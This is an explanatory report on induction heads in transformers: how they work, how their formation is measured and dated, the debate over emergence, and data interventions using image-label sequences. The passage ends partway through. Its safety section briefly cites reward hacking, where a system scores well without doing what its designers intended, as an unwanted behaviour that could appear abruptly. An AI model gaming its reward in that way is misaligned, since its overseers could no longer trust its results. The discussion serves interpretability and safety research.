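# Induction heads and how changing the training data shifts when they form

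## What an induction head does and how its formation is measured

An induction head is a small component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. When a text contains token A followed by B, and A later appears again, an induction head raises the model's probability that B comes next. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic coined the name in 2021 by analogy with inductive reasoning, since what followed A before will probably follow it again. This rule lets a model use names, phrases and patterns that appear in its input but never appeared in its training data. In the smallest transformers, induction heads account for most of what the model gains from having a long input.

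Induction heads are among the best understood parts of neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attempts to reverse-engineer such networks, uses them as a case study three times. An untrained model has no induction heads. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) reported in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that they form abruptly, early in training. The timing depends partly on the training text, and researchers have shifted it by changing that text. Interpreting those experiments takes some knowledge of the circuit and careful attention to measurement, because "earlier", "faster" and "stronger" are three different results that are easy to confuse on a graph.

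### The parts of a transformer that matter here

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-2, an older OpenAI model common in this research, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given a sequence, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and the standard softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The next-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls.

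Training proceeds in steps, also called updates. At each step, the model processes a batch of sequences, and the training algorithm adjusts its weights to lower the loss on that batch. The batch size B is the number of sequences per step, and the context size C is the number of tokens in each sequence, so each step covers B × C tokens.

Inside the model, each position in the sequence has a running vector called the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token at that position, and every layer takes it as input and adds something to it. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information between positions. (Most transformers also have feed-forward networks, or MLPs, which work on each position alone; some experiments leave them out and use "attention-only" models.) From the stream at each position a head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The better the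 query at position i fits the key at an earlier position j, the larger the attention weight α from i to j. The weights from any one position sum to 1. The head then adds up the values v in proportion to these weights, multiplies the total by an output matrix W_O, and adds the result to the stream at position i:

$$o_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{i,j}\, v_j\Big)\, W_O$$

An attention head uses queries and keys to determine which positions it takes information from, and values and the output matrix to determine what information it moves. Researchers can study these two steps separately because they use separate weights. After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix U converts the stream at each position into logits.

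### The circuit on a five-token sequence

A reader who sees "Ada Birch smiled and Ada" would guess that "Birch" comes next. If each word is one token, two attention heads in different layers can together produce the same guess.

The head in the earlier layer is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the position just before and copies that token's identity into the residual stream without overwriting the encoding of the position's own token.

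| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds | Fits the query "Ada"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada | (nothing comes before) | no |
| 2 | Birch | preceded by "Ada" | yes |
| 3 | smiled | preceded by "Birch" | no |
| 4 | and | preceded by "smiled" | no |
| 5 | Ada | preceded by "and" | no |

The induction head sits in a later layer. At position 5, it forms its query from the current token, "Ada". It forms its keys from the "preceded by" information, and only the key at position 2 matches the query, so almost all the attention from position 5 goes to "Birch". The value at position 2 carries the identity of "Birch", which the output matrix uses to raise the logit for "Birch". Olsson and colleagues point out that the head uses the attended token's identity only for copying, not for matching.

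In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described a test of how well simple attention rules account for what heads do in two-layer attention-only models. Deleting a head raises the loss. Scherlis kept the head but replaced its attention with an idealised pattern, then measured how much of that increase this avoided. For the previous-token head, attending to exactly the preceding token avoided 99% of the increase. For the induction head, a simple version of the rule above avoided about 65%, and adding matches on two consecutive tokens raised this to about 75%. The remaining quarter, roughly, of the induction head's contribution came from something looser than literal matching.

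Olsson and colleagues also saw evidence in GPT-2 of a second mechanism, in which an earlier head at the repeated "Ada" fetches the position number of the first "Ada", and the induction head moves that number one place forward. They defined induction heads by their behaviour rather than their mechanism because the weights are much harder to analyse in large models with MLPs. When a random sequence of tokens is repeated, the head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Heads meet these conditions to varying degrees, so counting induction heads requires a cut-off.

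### Why one layer falls short

In the first layer, the stream at position 2 encodes "Birch" but nothing about the token before it. A first-layer head can compare "Ada" with "Birch", but its attention weight can't depend on whether "Ada" came directly before "Birch". An induction head therefore needs a head in an earlier layer to copy that information to position 2.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a one-layer transformer would have to be exponentially larger than a two-layer model that suffices. Their proof uses communication complexity, the study of how many bits two parties must exchange to compute something together. In rough outline, Anna holds N tokens, any of which might need copying, and Ben holds the rest of the sequence, including the earlier A, so he knows which of Anna's tokens comes after it. In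 a one-layer model, each token's key and value depend only on that token and its position. So Anna can add up her tokens' contributions to each head and send Ben the totals without knowing which token he needs. Ben adds his own contributions and obtains the model's answer. If the model is always right, Anna's message lets Ben recover any one of her N tokens, which a message much shorter than N cannot do. The size of the message depends on the size of the model, so the model must grow with N. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a guide to constructing transformers by hand, likewise states that a single layer whose size grows more slowly than the sequence length cannot compute the function.

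This statement is about growth, so a wide single layer might still work on short sequences. With ordinary training, however, the one-layer models of Olsson and colleagues never developed induction heads, while their models with two or more layers did.

### A rule, not a table of word pairs

A model can also predict the second half of a pair because the pair was common in training. "Francisco" is a good guess after "San" even if the city hasn't appeared earlier in the text. Predicting from knowledge stored in the weights is called in-weights learning. For pairs like this, that knowledge amounts to a table, and a full table for GPT-2's vocabulary would have about 2.5 billion entries.

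The induction circuit works for any tokens A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training, because it matches and copies whatever tokens are in the input. It can therefore predict "Birch" after a second "Ada" without having stored that name. This is in-context learning, in which a model uses text already in the input to improve its predictions without changing its weights. The rule gives the wrong prediction when the repetition does not hold, for instance when the second "Ada" is followed by "Lovelace". How often repetition holds in the training text strongly affects whether induction heads form.

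The same distinction explains why the standard tests use random tokens. A cruder kind of copying head attends to any earlier token that could plausibly come next, and on ordinary prose its behaviour can look like induction. In a random sequence, no token is a more plausible successor than any other. Olsson and colleagues chose random sequences so that only heads following the true induction rule would score well.

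### Scoring attention

The most widely used measure is the prefix-matching score. Take n random tokens and show the sequence twice, filling positions 1 to 2n. A token at position i in the second copy first appeared at position i − n, and the token that followed it stands at i − n + 1. The score is the head's average attention to that place:

$$\text{prefix matching} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} \alpha_{i,\;i-n+1}$$

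A perfect induction head scores 1. Researchers usually track the highest-scoring head, since one is enough to show that the circuit exists. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) used n = 50. Olsson and colleagues used 25 tokens repeated four times, which gives a head several earlier copies to attend to, so the two papers' scores are not strictly comparable.

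Chance attention makes induction heads harder to detect in very short contexts. In a context of four tokens, a head that attends at random gives each token an average weight of 0.25. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, simulated random attention and found that a weight had to reach 0.72 in a context of four tokens, 0.35 with eight tokens and 0.16 with sixteen to count as above chance at the 1% level. Several of their short-context models had fairly high scores but no induction heads.

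Experiments that pair images with labels contain no repeated random text, so they need a variant of the usual measure. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, use one they call induction strength. In the sequence "A 0 B 1 A", the correct answer is 0, and induction strength is the attention from the final A to the 0 minus its attention to the 1. A head that attends equally to both labels scores zero.

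### Scoring what the head does to the output

An induction head must attend to the right token and also raise that token's logit. In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that attended to exactly the right place but lowered the logit of the token there. These heads do well on prefix matching but are not induction heads. In a milder case, a head in a 40-layer model that helped translate between languages scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on a copying scale from −1 to 1. Olsson and colleagues guessed that later layers still had to process its output.

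Logit attribution addresses this gap by measuring how far a head's output directly favours the right token. Multiplying the head's output at position i by the unembedding matrix gives its contribution to every logit, $c_i = o_i U$. Subtract the mean, keep only the positive part (written $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ below), and compute what share of the boost to the tokens in the test sequence goes to the correct one:

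$$\text{logit attribution} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} \frac{[\,c_i(x_{i-n+1})\,]_+}{\sum_{t \in x}[\,c_i(t)\,]_+}$$

Here x is the test sequence, and the right token is the one an induction head should promote. The measure covers only the direct path from the head to the output. It excludes what the head contributes through later layers, so it can understate the effect of a head like the translation head.

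Prefix matching and logit attribution usually rise together, and Aoyama and colleagues mostly report prefix matching alone. But on some very repetitive artificial data, they found that models scored low on prefix matching and high on logit attribution, perhaps because the models had reached the same behaviour by a different mechanism. The authors do not explain this result.

### Scoring the whole model

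Associative recall is the same test applied to the model's predictions instead of to a single head. Accuracy is the share of tokens in the second copy that the model ranks first:

$$\text{recall accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} \mathbf{1}\,[\,\hat{x}_i = x_i\,]$$

where $\hat{x}_i$ is the model's top prediction. (Nothing announces that the sequence is about to start over, so the first token of the second copy is a pure guess and even a perfect copier tops out near 98% for n = 50.) Mean rank replaces the yes-or-no with the correct token's place in the model's ordering of the vocabulary:

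$$\text{mean rank} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} \text{rank}_i(x_i)$$

The choice between mean rank and accuracy affects when an induction head appears to form. If training moves the correct token from 50,257th place to second, mean rank improves greatly but accuracy does not change. In a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters, Aoyama and colleagues found that prefix matching, logit attribution and mean rank all changed abruptly at about the same time, and accuracy changed slightly later. In a model trained with a batch size of 512, recall seemed never to develop when measured by accuracy, but mean rank showed the usual sudden improvement.

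The broadest measure leaves copying behind. Olsson and colleagues define the in-context learning score as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts:

$$\text{in-context learning score} = L_{500} - L_{50}$$

A more negative score means the model's predictions improve more with the 450 tokens in between. A score of −0.4 means that, on geometric average, the model gives the correct 500th token about one and a half times the probability it gives the correct 50th.

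This score uses real text but has two limitations. First, it comes out nearly the same for a tiny two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters, because large models build up most of their lead within the first ten tokens, well before the measurement starts. The score can therefore help show whether a model has acquired this ability, but it is almost no help in ranking models by it. Second, the score can improve for the wrong reason. It usually got better when Olsson and colleagues deleted heads other than induction heads. They attribute this to the deletion damaging ordinary prediction, which left more errors for context to correct.

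### Putting a date on the rise

A prefix-matching curve typically stays flat near zero, rises steeply, then plateaus. Researchers have used several conventions to pick a single time on the curve as the emergence point.

Aoyama and Wilcox mark formation at the first saved checkpoint where the score exceeds a fixed threshold. They preferred a threshold because it is less sensitive to small fluctuations than the method Angelica Chen and colleagues used in earlier work on syntax. Aoyama and Wilcox describe that method as finding the point where the slope grows the most, while Aoyama and colleagues later summarised it as the "sharpest slope". These are different points, because the slope of an S-shaped curve grows fastest near the start of the rise and is steepest halfway up.

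Aoyama and colleagues fit three straight segments to the curve and take the first knot, where the flat stretch meets the rise, as the emergence point. The fit also gives the slope of the rise. They call a change in the emergence point "shifting" and a change in the slope "slanting"; this report uses "shift" and "slope change". A third quantity, final strength, is the score at the end of training.

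Two invented curves show why the convention matters. The reference curve starts at 0.02, begins to rise at step 1,000, gains 0.4 per thousand steps and levels off at 0.82. The comparison curve differs from it in one respect at a time.

| Comparison curve | Rise begins (first knot) | Gain per 1,000 steps | Final score | Passes 0.3 at step | Passes 0.5 at step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as reference | 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.82 | 1,700 | 2,200 |
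| Shift | 2,000 | 0.4 | 0.82 | 2,700 | 3,200 |
| Slope change | 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 2,400 | 3,400 |
| Lower final strength | 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.42 | 1,700 | never |

The first knot, where the rise begins, moves only when the whole curve shifts. A threshold also gives a later date when the curve starts rising on time but climbs more slowly. Which of these two curves appears later depends on the threshold, with the shifted curve last at 0.3 and the slower one last at 0.5. At a threshold of 0.5, a model with weaker heads appears to have none. The steepest-slope method doesn't separate the shifted and slower curves either. If their corners are rounded into an S-shape, it dates both to step 3,000. A paper reporting that a change to the data "delayed" induction heads may therefore be describing a later start or only a slower climb, depending on how it measured formation.

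Using the knot to date formation requires a curve that actually has three stretches. Runs where the heads never form have no knot, so Aoyama and colleagues had to leave them out of their comparison of dates. Every method also depends on how often the experimenters saved the model. Aoyama and colleagues kept 30 checkpoints per run, spaced 10 million tokens apart between 10 and 100 million tokens and 100 million apart after that, so late dates are much less precise than early ones. They judged that Pythia was the only public model family with early enough checkpoints. The first checkpoint for the OLMo models comes after 4 billion tokens, when the heads have probably already formed.

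### Steps or tokens

The horizontal axis can count training steps or tokens processed. They are linked by a simple identity, in which U is the number of steps and N the number of tokens:

$$N = U \times B \times C$$

If two runs use the same batch size and context size, training steps and tokens processed are proportional, so both measures agree on which run formed induction heads first. If either size differs, they can disagree. For example, suppose two models have a context size of 1,024, and induction heads form at step 3,000 with a batch size of 16 and at step 1,000 with a batch size of 128. The large-batch model forms them earlier in steps but later in tokens (about 131 million versus 49 million), because each of its steps processes eight times as much text and it still needs a third as many steps.

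The figures are made up, but Aoyama and colleagues found the same reversal in trained models. With smaller batches and shorter contexts, induction heads emerged after more steps but fewer tokens. Both answers are correct, because steps count weight updates and tokens count the text processed. Either unit works if an experiment changes only the repetitions in the text. Lengthening the context changes the amount of text per step as well as the contents of each sequence, so "earlier" is ambiguous unless the unit is given.

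## The sudden formation seen in language models, and why it became a standard example of emergence

The claim that induction heads form suddenly comes from an experiment in which Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. The small models had one to six layers, some with MLPs and some without. A series of larger models ranged from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. The researchers also retrained the small models on a collection of internet books and trained a few models with a modified architecture. Each model had a single training run.

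Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads appeared early in training in every model with more than one layer, in a window of roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In-context learning rose in the same window. Before it, the loss on the 500th token of a text was less than 0.15 nats below the loss on the 50th (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). Afterwards the gap was about 0.4 nats and stayed there for the rest of training. Olsson and colleagues called this a phase change, by analogy with melting ice.

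The ordinary training loss also showed a "bump", a short stretch in which it fell more steeply than just before. Loss curves normally flatten steadily, and these did so everywhere else. A visible bump is surprising because the loss is averaged over so many tokens that learning arithmetic, for example, would change it too little to see. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little gain from context. The loss curves of the deeper small models first diverged from the one-layer curve at the bump.

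The change is sudden only in a relative sense. In the small models it came somewhat earlier than the main reported window, between about 1 and 3 billion tokens. The researchers saved these models every 50 million tokens or so, which gave them dozens of snapshots of the change, but it took up as much as a fifth of the 10-billion-token training run. For the large models, the window comes 1 to 2% of the way through training, but the researchers saved those models only each time the number of steps doubled. One snapshot fell at 2.15 billion tokens and the next, in most of these models, at about 4.3 billion, so only one was inside the window. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that a coincidence in timing is weaker evidence with only 15 points to compare.

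The researchers also checked whether a scheduled change in the training settings could have triggered the phase change. Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, dropped at about 5 billion tokens, too late to have caused the phase change in the small models. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rose until 1.5 billion tokens. This overlaps with the start of the small models' phase change, so the check does not fully rule out the learning rate as a cause.

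Models that shared a dataset also saw the text in the same order, so the agreement in timing across model sizes could partly reflect something at that point in the data. The models trained on books went through the same kind of change, so the change doesn't depend on one particular dataset. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) has since found, in other models, that the samples with the most influence on induction heads are spread evenly across training, which makes a special batch of text an unlikely trigger. But Olsson and colleagues did not vary the order of the text or the amount of repetition while holding everything else fixed.

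### Repeated names get easier and broken repetitions get harder

To find out what had changed in the models' predictions, Olsson and colleagues compared the loss on individual tokens at the start and end of the phase change. One of their texts was the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book. Most of the differences occurred at tokens that were part of a repetition.

The phrase "The Dursleys" occurs several times in the paragraph and is four tokens long, ending in "leys". During the phase change, the model became much better at predicting "leys" in a later occurrence, where it could copy the ending from an earlier one. But its loss went up on "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", which comes after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley". After the phase change, the model predicted that "Mrs" would again be followed by "D", the first token of "Dursley".

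The mistake is more informative than the improvement, because getting better at English in general would not make a model worse at predicting "Mrs Potter". An induction head makes this error because it copies what followed "Mrs" earlier. Copying improves predictions overall only if repeated words are followed by the same word often enough, and several of the later data interventions vary how often this happens.

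Olsson and colleagues say that evidence from one paragraph is anecdotal. For a broader comparison, they took 10,000 texts, picked one token from each, and recorded how the loss on each token changed during the phase change. These measurements became useful when they started removing heads.

### Moving the date by changing the architecture

Olsson and colleagues considered whether induction heads and in-context learning might emerge together because of a common cause, with the phase change being the point at which a model learns to combine its layers in general. Induction heads would then be only one of several mechanisms to appear, and the others might account for much of the in-context learning.

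Their response was to make induction heads easier to build and see whether in-context learning moved with them. The "smeared key" architecture does the previous-token head's job within a single layer, by mixing each key with its predecessor:

$$k_j^{\text{smeared}} = \sigma(a_h)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(a_h)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $k_j$ is the key that head h computes at position j, and $a_h$ is one extra number per head, which the model learns along with its other weights. The function σ maps $a_h$ to a value between 0 and 1. At 1 the head works as usual, and at 0 every position uses the key of the position before it. In "Ada Birch smiled and Ada", the key at "Birch" would then be the key for "Ada", and the final "Ada" could match it without help from another head. The formula doesn't change the values, so the head still copies "Birch", and one layer can do what normally takes two.

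If induction heads are responsible for the jump in in-context learning, a one-layer model with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and a two-layer model with them might do so earlier than usual. Both predictions came true, while an ordinary one-layer model trained in the same way never went through the phase change. The result for the one-layer model with smeared keys is evidence against the common-cause explanation, at least in small models, because a one-layer model can't combine layers. Olsson and colleagues draw a narrower conclusion, that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain from context. Larger models may have other mechanisms as well.

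Olsson and colleagues reported that the change came earlier in the smeared two-layer model than in the ordinary one. They did not describe the effect as a change in slope or final strength. Both models had the same training, so position in the data cannot by itself have determined when the change came.

Barez and colleagues treat smeared keys as the forerunner of later attempts to control where and when a mechanism forms during training. The method is to train two models that differ in one respect and compare when the heads appear. Data interventions use the same method but change the training text, or which tokens count towards the loss, instead of the architecture.

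### Removing heads, and grading the evidence

The smeared-key experiment shows that induction heads can cause the jump, but not how much of a finished model's in-context learning they account for. To measure that, Olsson and colleagues removed heads one at a time from saved snapshots of the small models, more than 50,000 removals in all. They first ran the model normally and recorded its attention weights, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and the attention weights held at their recorded values. If the attention weights had been free to change, removing a previous-token head would also have disabled the induction head that depends on it.

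In the small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Removing an induction head also shifted the losses on the 10,000 sample tokens in the opposite direction to the phase change. However, a six-layer attention-only model developed a head late in training that was not an induction head, and removing it had a similar effect. In a six-layer model with MLPs, removing one of the induction heads changed the in-context learning score in the wrong direction. Olsson and colleagues list both exceptions as unexplained.

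The effect of removing a head is easiest to interpret in attention-only models, where the logits are close to a sum of each head's contribution. In models with MLPs, removing a head can disturb a later MLP in ways unrelated to the head's normal function. No heads were removed in the large models. The compute required grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power 1.33, so testing a model a thousand times larger takes about ten thousand times as much compute.

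Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence accordingly. They separated the claim that induction heads contribute *some* in-context learning from the claim that they contribute *most* of it:

| Claim | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Most in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

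The claim in the bottom right cell made the paper famous, but it has the weakest support. The steady score of 0.4 nats after the phase change doesn't establish it either, because a model can change how it uses context while its score stays the same. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) later tested the link at larger sizes by suppressing copying throughout training. The evidence that the heads themselves form abruptly doesn't depend on whether this claim is true.

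### Why researchers keep returning to this case

By 2022, researchers knew of other abrupt changes in machine learning. In "grokking", a network memorises its training examples and then, after much further training, suddenly starts to answer new ones correctly. But researchers had not explained what changed inside the network. Olsson and colleagues believed they were the first to do so for any phase change in machine learning.

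The discovery began when Chris Olah, a co-author, noticed the bump in a two-layer model's loss curve. He looked for the tokens whose losses had changed most, and from there made the connection to in-context learning. Few other abilities show up in a way that a researcher can notice before knowing what to look for.

The experiment also takes little compute, because two layers are enough. Aoyama and colleagues worked mainly with a two-layer model of 50 million parameters, trained on 1 billion tokens. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces a model to 19 numbers, three of which together form the induction head and drive the fall in loss. Outside researchers confirmed the basic finding at once. Redwood Research reliably found induction heads in its own two-layer models, and Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, found likely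 ones in the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo.

Lieberum also reported that a model learned induction easily from artificial sequences only four tokens long. Olsson and colleagues had speculated about a minimum context length for induction heads. Lieberum thought that any such minimum would be a property of the data and would depend on how useful induction is for the given task and dataset. Aoyama and colleagues' results fit this view, since their models formed no induction heads when trained on ordinary web text with contexts of four, eight or sixteen tokens.

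In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) calls the induction-head phase change "a standard reference point" for claims about emergence during training, and Barez and colleagues use it as their worked example of a phase transition.

### Emergence over training and emergence over model scale

"Emergence" has a second meaning that is easily confused with this one. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Their definition compares different models, whereas the phase change happens within one model during training. Graphs of the two can look identical, flat at first and then steep, but one has model size or computing power on the horizontal axis and the other has training steps or tokens.

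Induction heads hardly count as emergent by Wei and colleagues' definition. A two-layer model and a model with 13 billion parameters both form them at a similar point in training, with nearly the same gain in the in-context learning score. Only one-layer models don't form them, and that is because the circuit needs at least two layers, not because the models are too small.

Each point on a scale graph is a separately trained model, and there may be only a handful. OpenAI's GPT-3 family, a common source of examples, offered four sizes for outside testing. A researcher can add points to a training graph by saving the model more often, and can examine the model's internals just before and just after the rise. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) combines the two kinds of graph by plotting test performance against training loss, and finds that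 abilities appear once the loss falls below a certain level.

### Could the jump be an artefact of the metric?

An influential objection to emergence over scale comes from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argue that many reported jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows. The probability p of getting one token right then rises smoothly too:

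$$p(N) = \exp\!\big(-(N/c)^{b}\big), \qquad b<0$$

where c and b are constants. If a task counts as solved only when all K tokens of the answer are right, and errors are roughly independent, accuracy is about $p^K$. The expected number of wrong tokens is about $K(1-p)$, which changes in step with p. For an answer of five tokens, the two scores come out as follows:

| Probability of each token being right | All five right | Average number wrong |
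|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 8% | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

The right-hand column falls by the same amount each time, while the middle column stays low and then rises sharply. A small test set makes the effect worse, since a model that succeeds 3% of the time may score zero on 20 questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with the GPT-3 family. Accuracy on four- and five-digit answers jumped with model size, but the number of wrong tokens in the same answers fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores. The researchers also produced "emergent" abilities in image networks by scoring smooth improvement against a cut-off.

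They claimed only that some reported cases of emergence were mirages. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also objects to one of their tests, which divided the total improvement by a typical step between neighbouring model sizes and counted a jump only if the result exceeded 100. Scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90% for four successive models would give a result of only 8.5. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* reports jumps that remain when the metric changes. On two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, performance rose at the same level of training loss whether the researchers measured accuracy, the probability of the correct answer or a squared-error score.

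Schaeffer and colleagues wrote about scale, but their arithmetic works just as well for training time, so the same test should apply to induction heads. Recall accuracy is the suspect measure because it is all-or-nothing. But in Aoyama and colleagues' model, attention, logit attribution and mean rank jumped slightly before accuracy did, so using accuracy made the jump appear slightly later but did not create it.

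These other measures are not perfectly neutral either. When thousands of tokens have almost the same low probability, a small improvement can carry the right token past many of them, so mean rank can move fast for little reason. Attention weights come out of a softmax, which can also turn steady growth into a steep rise. Imagine a head choosing among 100 positions, where the query fits the right key better than each of the others by an amount d. The right position gets the weight

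$$\alpha = \frac{e^{d}}{e^{d}+99}$$

As d goes from 0 to 8 in steps of 2, this attention weight goes from 0.01 to 0.07, 0.36, 0.80 and 0.97. The fit improves evenly, but the attention follows the familiar S-shape. This softmax is part of the model, not the researcher's scoring, so the change in attention is real. At d = 2 the head passes on very little of the right token, and at d = 6 it passes on mostly that token. The example suggests one way in which gradual changes to a model's weights can produce a sudden change in what it does.

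The loss is the best test of the metric objection because it is continuous and is the quantity that Schaeffer and colleagues expected to be smooth. The bump in the loss curve and the in-context learning score, which is calculated from the loss, both show the change. The objection therefore doesn't explain away the sudden formation of induction heads, though it may still apply to claims about scale.

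Recent work has mostly treated the objection as advice on measurement. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, still introduces emergent abilities as appearing with scale, but immediately gives the metric argument against them. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) follows Schaeffer and colleagues on the need for continuous measures of a model's internals, and still reports abrupt changes. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all. They add that a model as a whole can change sharply without a sharp change in any of its parts. In controlled experiments by Singh and colleagues, many heads developed gradually, and their contributions added up to an abrupt improvement.

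### The ability lasts, but the heads change

The original account has needed one correction, because Olsson and colleagues' graphs can give the impression that a model forms its induction heads during the phase change and then keeps them. Xu checked this in three public models, Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE, each with about 1 billion active parameters. OLMoE uses only part of its weights for any one token.

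Induction heads formed early in all three models, by about 6 billion tokens in Pythia, by about 10 billion in OLMo, and by the first public checkpoint, at 20 billion, in OLMoE. These are the latest points at which they could have formed. Xu's Pythia checkpoints skip from 1.1 billion tokens to 6.3 billion, so the heads there could have formed within the window of 2.5 to 5 billion. But when Xu compared each model's first set of induction heads with its set at the end of training, only about a third of the heads found in either set were in both. In OLMo the difference came entirely from new heads. In Pythia and OLMoE, some of the strongest early heads lost the induction pattern.

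Those heads changed in different ways as training continued. Removing a group of three from Pythia when they first formed lowered accuracy on a copying test by 10.2 percentage points. By the end of training, they attended almost entirely to the first token of the text, and removing them made no real difference. One of OLMoE's strongest early heads instead came to attend to the earlier copy of the current token. It no longer passed Xu's test for an induction head, but removing it still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. Each model had only one training run, so another run might well lose different heads. In experiments on timing, a curve of the highest-scoring head can therefore stay level while one head replaces another.

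### Why abrupt change matters for safety

Olsson and colleagues gave a safety reason for studying the phase change. If abilities can form abruptly during training or as models grow, unwanted behaviour could too, and researchers would have little time to prepare. Their example was reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Earlier research had found that reward hacking can also begin abruptly. Induction heads are harmless, but they let researchers trace an abrupt change from the weights to the loss.

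Barez and colleagues point out that safety tests on a half-trained model reveal little about the finished one if a small amount of further training can add a new ability, and that forecasts from small models may fail for large ones. The metric objection partly weakens this concern. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI presented Schaeffer and colleagues' paper as a reason to worry less about unpredictable abilities in larger models. If the right continuous measure rises smoothly, it can give a warning before the all-or-nothing score changes, but someone has to know which measure to watch. For many dangerous tasks, the all-or-nothing score is still the one that matters, because an attack that nearly works does no damage.

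Induction heads are a fairly mild example of the problem. They form in tiny models as well as large ones, so anyone who had studied a two-layer model would have known to expect them. Researchers could not learn about an ability that appears only in the largest models by studying small ones. They would have to rely on signs inside the model that come before the behaviour, such as a partly built circuit. Barez and colleagues caution that nearly all the evidence for such signs comes from researchers who already knew what had formed by the end of training and went back through the saved checkpoints to look for its beginnings.

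## Image and label sequences: clustered and rare classes

Ordinary text mixes many kinds of repetition, so training on it can't show which property of the text leads a model to learn from context. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), mostly at DeepMind, trained transformers on an artificial task in which they could vary one property at a time. The task used sequences of handwritten characters and labels. They measured only the models' answers and did not look for induction heads. Later work linked a simpler version of the task to the heads.

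### The task and its two tests

The images come from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from many alphabets, with 20 handwritten examples of each. Each character is a class with a number as its label, and in most of the experiments that number stays the same throughout training. A training sequence has eight images, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image, the query, whose label the model has to predict.

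In a bursty sequence, the query's class appears three times among the eight context images. A second class also appears three times, so the model can't succeed by giving the most common label. In a non-bursty sequence, all the images are random draws from the full set. With 1,600 classes, the query's class appears in the context in only about one in 200 of these sequences.

A model can answer a bursty sequence by finding a matching image in the context and copying its label, or by remembering the label from earlier training. Two tests separate these strategies. The in-context test uses four images of each of two characters that the model never saw in training, and randomly assigns the characters the labels 0 and 1 in every sequence, so stored associations don't help. The score compares only the model's outputs for 0 and 1, so chance accuracy is 50%. The in-weights test uses familiar characters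 with their usual labels, but leaves the query's class out of the context. Chance accuracy on this test is usually 1 in 1,600.

### One bursty and one non-bursty sequence

Chan and colleagues' slides show a bursty sequence with the context labels 821, 821, 45, 216, 579, 821, 216 and 216. The query could be another drawing of character 821. A non-bursty sequence could have the same query but the context labels 121, 1136, 907, 45, 1008, 579, 134 and 436.

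The table shows illustrative losses, in nats, for four ways of answering. Every strategy except the even guess puts 95% of the probability on its answer, or splits that 95% among its candidates, and spreads the other 5% over all 1,600 labels.

| Strategy | Bursty sequence | Non-bursty sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Guess evenly among all labels | 7.38 | 7.38 |
| Copy a context label at random | 1.03 | 10.37 |
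| Find the closest image and copy its label | 0.05 | 10.37 |
| Recall the label from the weights | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Matching and recall do equally well on the bursty sequence. On the non-bursty one, matching is worse than guessing because the right label isn't there to copy. Recall therefore has the lowest loss on any mixture of the two, but the model must first learn 1,600 separate associations, whereas matching is a single rule that every bursty sequence helps to train. If 90% of sequences are bursty, matching brings the average loss down to 1.08 before the model has memorised anything.

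### What each property of the data did

When Chan and colleagues raised the share of bursty sequences, accuracy rose on the in-context test and fell on the in-weights test. Some models trained with fewer bursty sequences gained the ability to learn from context and then partly lost it.

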